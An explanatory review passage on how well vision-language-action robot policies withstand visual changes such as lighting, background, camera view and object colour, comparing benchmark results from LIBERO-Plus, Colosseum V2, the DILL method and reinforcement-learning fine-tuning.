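Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. They usually build on networks trained on huge collections of images and text. Most learn to act by imitation, copying the actions in recorded demonstrations, and never receive a reward. Their failures are therefore evidence about how image-based policies respond to a new appearance, but not about the effect of reinforcement learning.

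In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such policies on simulated manipulation tasks under seven kinds of change. These include changes to lighting and to the textures of the tabletop and scene, but object colour was not varied separately. The table gives percentage success rates for six of the policies.

| Policy | Unchanged | New lighting | New background textures | New camera view |
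|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 0.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 58.3 |

Large-scale pretraining did not guarantee robustness. OpenVLA learned from more than 900,000 demonstrations, yet new lighting reduced its success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different method of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to particular tasks), still succeeded 85.8% of the time under new lighting. Without its wrist camera, it succeeded 68.2% of the time, so the extra camera accounts for only part of the difference.

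The wrist camera still matters a great deal. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the other camera, three of the policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When they blacked out both, success fell almost to zero. They argue that lighting mainly alters the wide view of the scene, while the close-up from the wrist changes less. If so, a policy can withstand new lighting because one of its camera views hardly changes, rather than because its network has learned to compensate.

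A policy can also pass a recolouring test by reaching for a remembered place, without identifying the object. Several policies did almost as well when Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, but much worse when the target was in a new place. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different object, the policies tended to carry out the original task. To rule out reliance on a remembered place, a test would have to move the object as well as recolour it.

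### Does a better visual network lose less?

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) changed the colour and texture of objects, the colour of the light, table and background, and the camera position, and they also added distracting objects. They compared two imitation-learning policies. ACT was trained from scratch on 100 demonstrations per task and has an image network of about 11 million parameters. π0.5 was pretrained on a large body of images, text and robot data, and its image network has about 400 million parameters.

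| Policy and tasks | Success without changes | Average loss under visual changes |
|---|---|---|
| ACT, one arm | 29.2% | 28.6% |
| π0.5, one arm | 21.2% | 7.7% |
| ACT, two arms | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| π0.5, two arms | 12.6% | 9.9% |

Morgan and colleagues suggest that pretraining and the larger image network made π0.5 more robust. The comparison cannot separate these two causes, and the policies also differ in design and training. The losses are averages over all the visual changes, so they do not measure robustness to object colour alone.

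π0.5 also had less to lose. It is not clear whether the losses are percentage points or shares of the original success, and the averages exclude tasks on which a policy succeeded less than 10% of the time. On the two-arm tasks, though, ACT probably stayed ahead after the changes on either reading. As a rough guide, subtracting the losses as points leaves about 15% for ACT and 3% for π0.5, and treating them as shares leaves about 32% and 11%. A user who wants the task done might still prefer the less robust policy.

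The simulated tests predicted results on a real robot fairly well. Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on hardware with ACT, using six kinds of change, including new colours for the object, the table, the background and the light. After they divided each score by the score without changes, simulation and hardware differed by 12 percentage points on average. They ran only 20 trials for each combination, so some of that difference is due to chance.

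### Teaching a robot policy which differences to ignore

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines pretraining with a version of the idea behind SODA. Its method, DILL, shows an encoder the same short clip of a robot's movements under two different appearances and trains it to give both the same description. A second encoder learns to describe the appearance and ignore the movement. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's description of the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose its actions.

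The table compares DILL with a policy of the same design trained on the same altered clips but without DILL's objective. It gives their success rates, in per cent, on the visual changes in LIBERO-Plus.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
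| Same design, altered clips only | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

The alterations in DILL's training included new viewpoints, new surroundings and degraded images, much the same kinds of change as in the test, so DILL was to some extent trained for the test. The comparison policy was too, yet it averaged only 38.2%. Seeing varied images was evidently not enough, and the objective that trained the network to ignore certain differences made a large contribution.

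DILL scored higher than OpenVLA-OFT on average across the four kinds of change, but only because of the camera and noise tests. OpenVLA-OFT did better under new lighting and much better with new backgrounds, the two changes closest to the colour shifts in games and mazes.

### Does reinforcement learning help robot policies?

RIPT-VLA allows a limited comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning, because it uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a policy trained by imitation, with a reward for completing the task. In LIBERO-Plus, it performed almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT. It did 2.1 percentage points better under new lighting, 2.0 points worse with new backgrounds and 1.4 points worse with a new camera view.

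This is not surprising if the reward came only from the original scenes, because training would not discourage a shortcut that works there. There may also have been little left to learn. At a success rate of 97%, all eight attempts in a group succeed 78% of the time (0.97⁸), and an algorithm that learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones learns nothing from such a group.

The result is therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning could achieve with varied scenes. A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of the same policy on the same randomly recoloured scenes, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and then compare them under a kind of change that neither was trained on.
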